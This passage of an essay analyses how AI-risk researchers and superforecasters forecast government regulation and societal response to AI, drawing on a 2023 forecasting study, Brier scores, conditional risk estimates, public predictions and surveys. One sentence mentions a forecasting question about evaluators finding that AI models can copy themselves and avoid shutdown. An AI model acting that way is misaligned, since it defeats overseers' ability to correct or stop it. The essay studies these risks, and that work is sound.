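The concerned group's low figure may also reflect high hopes for the technology, since people who expect AI to be either wonderful or fatal have little reason to expect it to go unused. The group gave a 38% chance that people would deploy powerful AI and that well-being in the median country would exceed 8 out of 10, compared with about 5.7 in 2020–2022. The skeptics gave that outcome a 13.5% chance.

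### Forecasts of regulation

The study's forecasts about government action suggest the opposite. Participants spent about ten minutes on each flash forecast in the table and about an hour on each in-depth forecast. The percentages are group medians.

| Event by 2030 | Type | Concerned | Skeptics | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | Flash | 80% | 10% | No general federal requirement |
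| At least 4 of 12 listed US policy ideas are being implemented | Flash | 65% | 15% | Open; no general federal law on advanced AI |
| US government has formally implemented at least 5 of the same 12 | In-depth | 36% | 50% | Open; harder to meet than the version above |
| An international body, including the US and China, verifies AI standards | Flash | 25% | 15% | A dialogue between the two, but no such body |
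| Countries enforce a pause in AI research of at least six months | Flash | 5% | 3% | None |

The concerned group thought government action more likely than the skeptics did on every flash question in the table. The gap was largest for "regulation requiring testing of AI systems before they are deployed". Loose wording could explain some of the gap, because the question left open which AI systems the regulation must cover. Makers of some medical devices that use AI already had to show American regulators evidence that the devices worked before selling them. A participant who thought a narrow rule would count could reasonably give a much higher number than one who imagined a law covering every chatbot. Only seven concerned participants and ten skeptics answered the question, so one or two unusual readings could have moved either median.

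The twelve policy ideas came from a list published in April 2023 by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. They included testing requirements, licences to develop the most advanced models, and money for safety research. When the organisers raised the threshold from four ideas to five and asked for an in-depth forecast, the concerned group's median fell from 65% to 36%, while the skeptics' median rose from 15% to 50%. Reaching five ideas cannot be more likely than reaching four, so the higher threshold does not explain the skeptics' rise. They may have studied the list and found ideas vague enough to count, or they may have noticed the US government's growing interest in AI that May.

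The Brier scores show how much depends on outcomes that are still unknown.

| Question | Outcome | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing required before deployment | It happens | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Testing required before deployment | It does not | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Five of the twelve ideas | It happens | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Five of the twelve ideas | It does not | 0.13 | 0.25 |

If the government does neither, the concerned group's average score will be about 0.38 and the skeptics' 0.13, where lower is better. The concerned group would have been wrong in expecting too much from government. The Congress that meets in January 2027 could still reverse this by passing a testing law.

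A high forecast for a law does not necessarily mean a high *r*, however. The organisers also asked participants to estimate the risk of catastrophe if each event happened, and calculated the risk their answers implied if it did not. For the median concerned participant, the risk was 21% with or without a testing requirement. It was 18% if five of the twelve policy ideas were adopted and 28% if they were not. With an enforced pause it was 9%, compared with 22% without one. The concerned group considered the testing requirement very likely and the pause very unlikely, even though the pause went with the largest drop in risk.

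This suggests that these researchers mainly doubted that governments would do enough, not that they would act at all. The Brier scores measure only how well they predicted whether governments would act. The conditional estimates are also hard to interpret, because a law can reduce the risk while its passage is a sign that the risk is high. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that governments might adopt strict rules because AI had become alarming. A participant who thought these two effects cancelled out would answer 21% both times, even if the law itself would save many lives.

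The concerned group gave a 10% chance that an AI system would be responsible for solving one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030, while the skeptics gave 20%. So the concerned group's high forecasts for regulation did not simply come from giving high numbers to every question.

### What a warning shot would change

The concerned group's forecasts about warning shots were even less stable. One question described two AI disasters before 2030. The first would kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days. The second, within three years of the first, would kill at least 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage. In the flash forecasts, the group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe was 37% if both disasters happened, much higher than if they did not. In the in-depth forecasts, the median was 17% if both happened and 23% if they did not.

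The small number of answers may partly explain the reversal. Six of eight concerned participants raised their estimates in the flash version, while three of seven did so in the in-depth version. With so few people, a couple of different answers can move the median enough to reverse the result. In-depth answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Rosenberg and colleagues treat the reversal as a reason to doubt how robust any of the forecasts are.

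Longer thought may also have led forecasters to consider society's response. A forecaster with ten minutes may only imagine an AI system powerful enough to kill 100,000 people, but with an hour she might also think about how governments would react. One concerned participant took the response into account on a related question, in which evaluators find that AI models can copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The participant wrote that such a finding makes it "more likely that there is an adequate policy response, and shortens timelines". If this explains the reversal, quick estimates of AI risk, including the many published ones that began as answers to an interviewer, tend to leave out society's response.

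But a forecaster could give the lower figure without expecting governments to respond. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes dangerous suddenly, with no visible disasters beforehand and a 30% risk of catastrophe. Otherwise it becomes dangerous gradually, with disasters along the way and a 16% risk of catastrophe. The overall risk is 23%. A forecaster who learns that two disasters have happened knows that AI is becoming dangerous gradually, so she should lower her estimate to 16% even if no government reacts.

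The organisers also clarified the question while participants were working on the in-depth version. For example, they said that AI drones in the war in Ukraine would not count and that a fall in share prices was not economic damage. These changes probably don't explain the lower figure, because a stricter definition should make the disasters sound worse.

The skeptics' median estimate rose from about 0.1% to 1.3% in the in-depth version if the same disasters happened, although they thought the disasters only 0.25% likely. Many of them expected society to respond well to early harm, and a second, larger disaster would suggest that it had not. A skeptic identified as James wrote that "it's not sufficient that an AI does something bad" to raise his forecast, because he expected people to do something about it.

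A companion project found a similar pattern. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters about which future events would most change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. The organisers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. A question scored highly only if it could change their estimates a lot and had a reasonable chance of doing so.

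The superforecasters' top question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and society would respond ineffectually. On average, they expected the answer to resolve about 6% of their uncertainty about extinction, compared with less than 0.3% for the best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites. The experts put more weight on advanced capabilities and on whether developers had aligned AI with human intentions.

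This supports the idea that superforecasters' low estimates depend heavily on expecting an adequate response, but it doesn't show whether their expectations or the experts' are right. The top question also combined the deaths with the failed response, so we can't tell from its score which would matter more. McCaslin and colleagues found their experts partly through recommendations from their funder and their own networks. Thirteen of the 21 put the chance of extinction above 10%, so this was another unusually worried group.

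### Predictions made in public

Some AI researchers have published, separately from any study, predictions about governments that were wrong, but not all in the same direction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have some form of government project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought it absurd that the government would leave superintelligence to a start-up.

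Aschenbrenner's forecast has a year or two left to come true, but private companies still build the leading American models. The government showed that it was willing to intervene in June 2026, when it temporarily barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, but that is far short of running the research itself. The Genesis Mission, a government AI programme that President Trump launched in November 2025, uses AI to speed up science and does not aim to build superintelligence. If nothing more happens by the end of 2028, Aschenbrenner will have overestimated the response.

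*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025, gives dates for government actions. In the scenario, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, but Chinese companies such as Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot were still releasing competing models late that year. The scenario has the Pentagon start contracting directly with the leading American AI company in late 2026. The Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, more than a year earlier. The scenario also has diplomats considering an AI arms-control treaty in August 2027. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI, which is much less than a treaty.

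American military purchasing therefore moved faster than Kokotajlo and his co-authors predicted, and diplomacy probably did too, while China moved more slowly. A scenario can follow only one path among many, so a few misses are weak evidence about their judgment. Neither the scenario nor *Situational Awareness* can be scored as a set of probabilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel allows a fairer comparison because AI experts and superforecasters answered the same question about when a government would restrict the release of an AI system. The two groups had the same median forecast for 2030. If the experts expected a restriction too late, the superforecasters, who do not work on AI, did too.

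### Machine-learning researchers in general

Most of the concerned group in the 2023 study were people who study AI risk, a small and unusual part of the field. Most machine-learning researchers work on making systems more capable or useful. Surveys of the wider field have included many questions about the technology but few about what governments would do.

The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Respondents estimated when AI would gain various capabilities and how likely very bad outcomes were. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Most thought society should give more priority to AI safety research, but that doesn't show whether they expected it to.

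Survey questions about trust come slightly closer to measuring how researchers expect governments and societies to respond. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers, who placed high trust in international and scientific organisations to manage AI in the public interest and little trust in national armed forces. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts and the American public, published in April 2025, 53% of the experts and 62% of the public had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In the same survey, 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far.

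In these figures, AI experts were if anything slightly more confident in government than everyone else, which does not suggest that they are unusually pessimistic about it. But answers about confidence cannot be scored for accuracy, and respondents could have read "effectively" in different ways, such as "strictly" or "without harming innovation".

### Possible sources of bias

How the 2023 study chose its groups could have produced a difference in *r* even if researchers in general were unbiased. Suppose researchers are equally likely to put *d* at 5% or 30% and, independently, equally likely to put *r* at 20%, 50% or 80%. Their average *r* is 50%. Those who estimate a risk above 10% all put *d* at 30% and *r* at 20% or 50%, so their average *r* is 35%, while those who estimate a risk as low as 1% all put *r* at 80% and *d* at 5%. An organiser who recruits one group with high risk estimates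 and another with low ones will therefore get two groups that also disagree about *r*.

Someone who believes governments will handle AI well has less reason to spend a career on AI safety, so the field may fill up with people who doubt it. These people also influence one another. In the study, the median concerned participant would have cut their risk estimate to 6% if at least three of five named safety researchers halved theirs, while the median skeptic would not have changed their estimate. An oversight, such as leaving regulation out of one's model, could therefore spread widely among people in the field, and their agreement would not be good evidence that they had checked for it.

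Advocacy could bias estimates in either direction. People who want governments to act have a reason to warn that they won't. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study argued that safety researchers also have a personal stake, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. The reader thought the superforecasters had much less to lose by changing their minds. But advocates also have reason to overestimate their chances of success, since few people campaign for a law they consider hopeless. The concerned group's 80% for a testing requirement looks more like an overestimate than an underestimate. The study published forecasts under aliases, which gave participants less reason to exaggerate for an audience.

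Insider knowledge could explain the same forecast without any bias. Some AI safety researchers knew people who were drafting proposals for Congress in 2023, and could see that a testing rule was among the most popular. Someone with that knowledge might still underestimate how many committees, companies and courts can stop a popular proposal. Insiders' knowledge is more useful for predicting what companies will do, and may justify some pessimism. One concerned participant called the leading laboratories reckless and said they neglected simple safety measures. If that was accurate, it was good judgment to expect companies to respond poorly.

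Researchers who build AI systems may have the opposite bias to those who worry about them. Someone who believes that engineers can keep advanced AI under control will think a modest response is enough and so give a high *r*. People who lose that belief may leave their company, which would make those who stay more optimistic on average. Several of the skeptics also expected engineers to solve the control problem, and most of them did not work in the industry, so people can be optimistic about control without a commercial motive.

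Another reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested distinguishing a general habit of thought from special pleading by checking whether people reason the same way about other subjects. To do this for the societal response, researchers could ask AI safety researchers, other machine-learning researchers and superforecasters to forecast how governments will act on pandemics, financial crises and AI over the next two years. If the safety researchers underestimated how much governments would do in all three fields, the likely cause would be general pessimism about government, whereas selection or advocacy would be more plausible if they did so only for AI.
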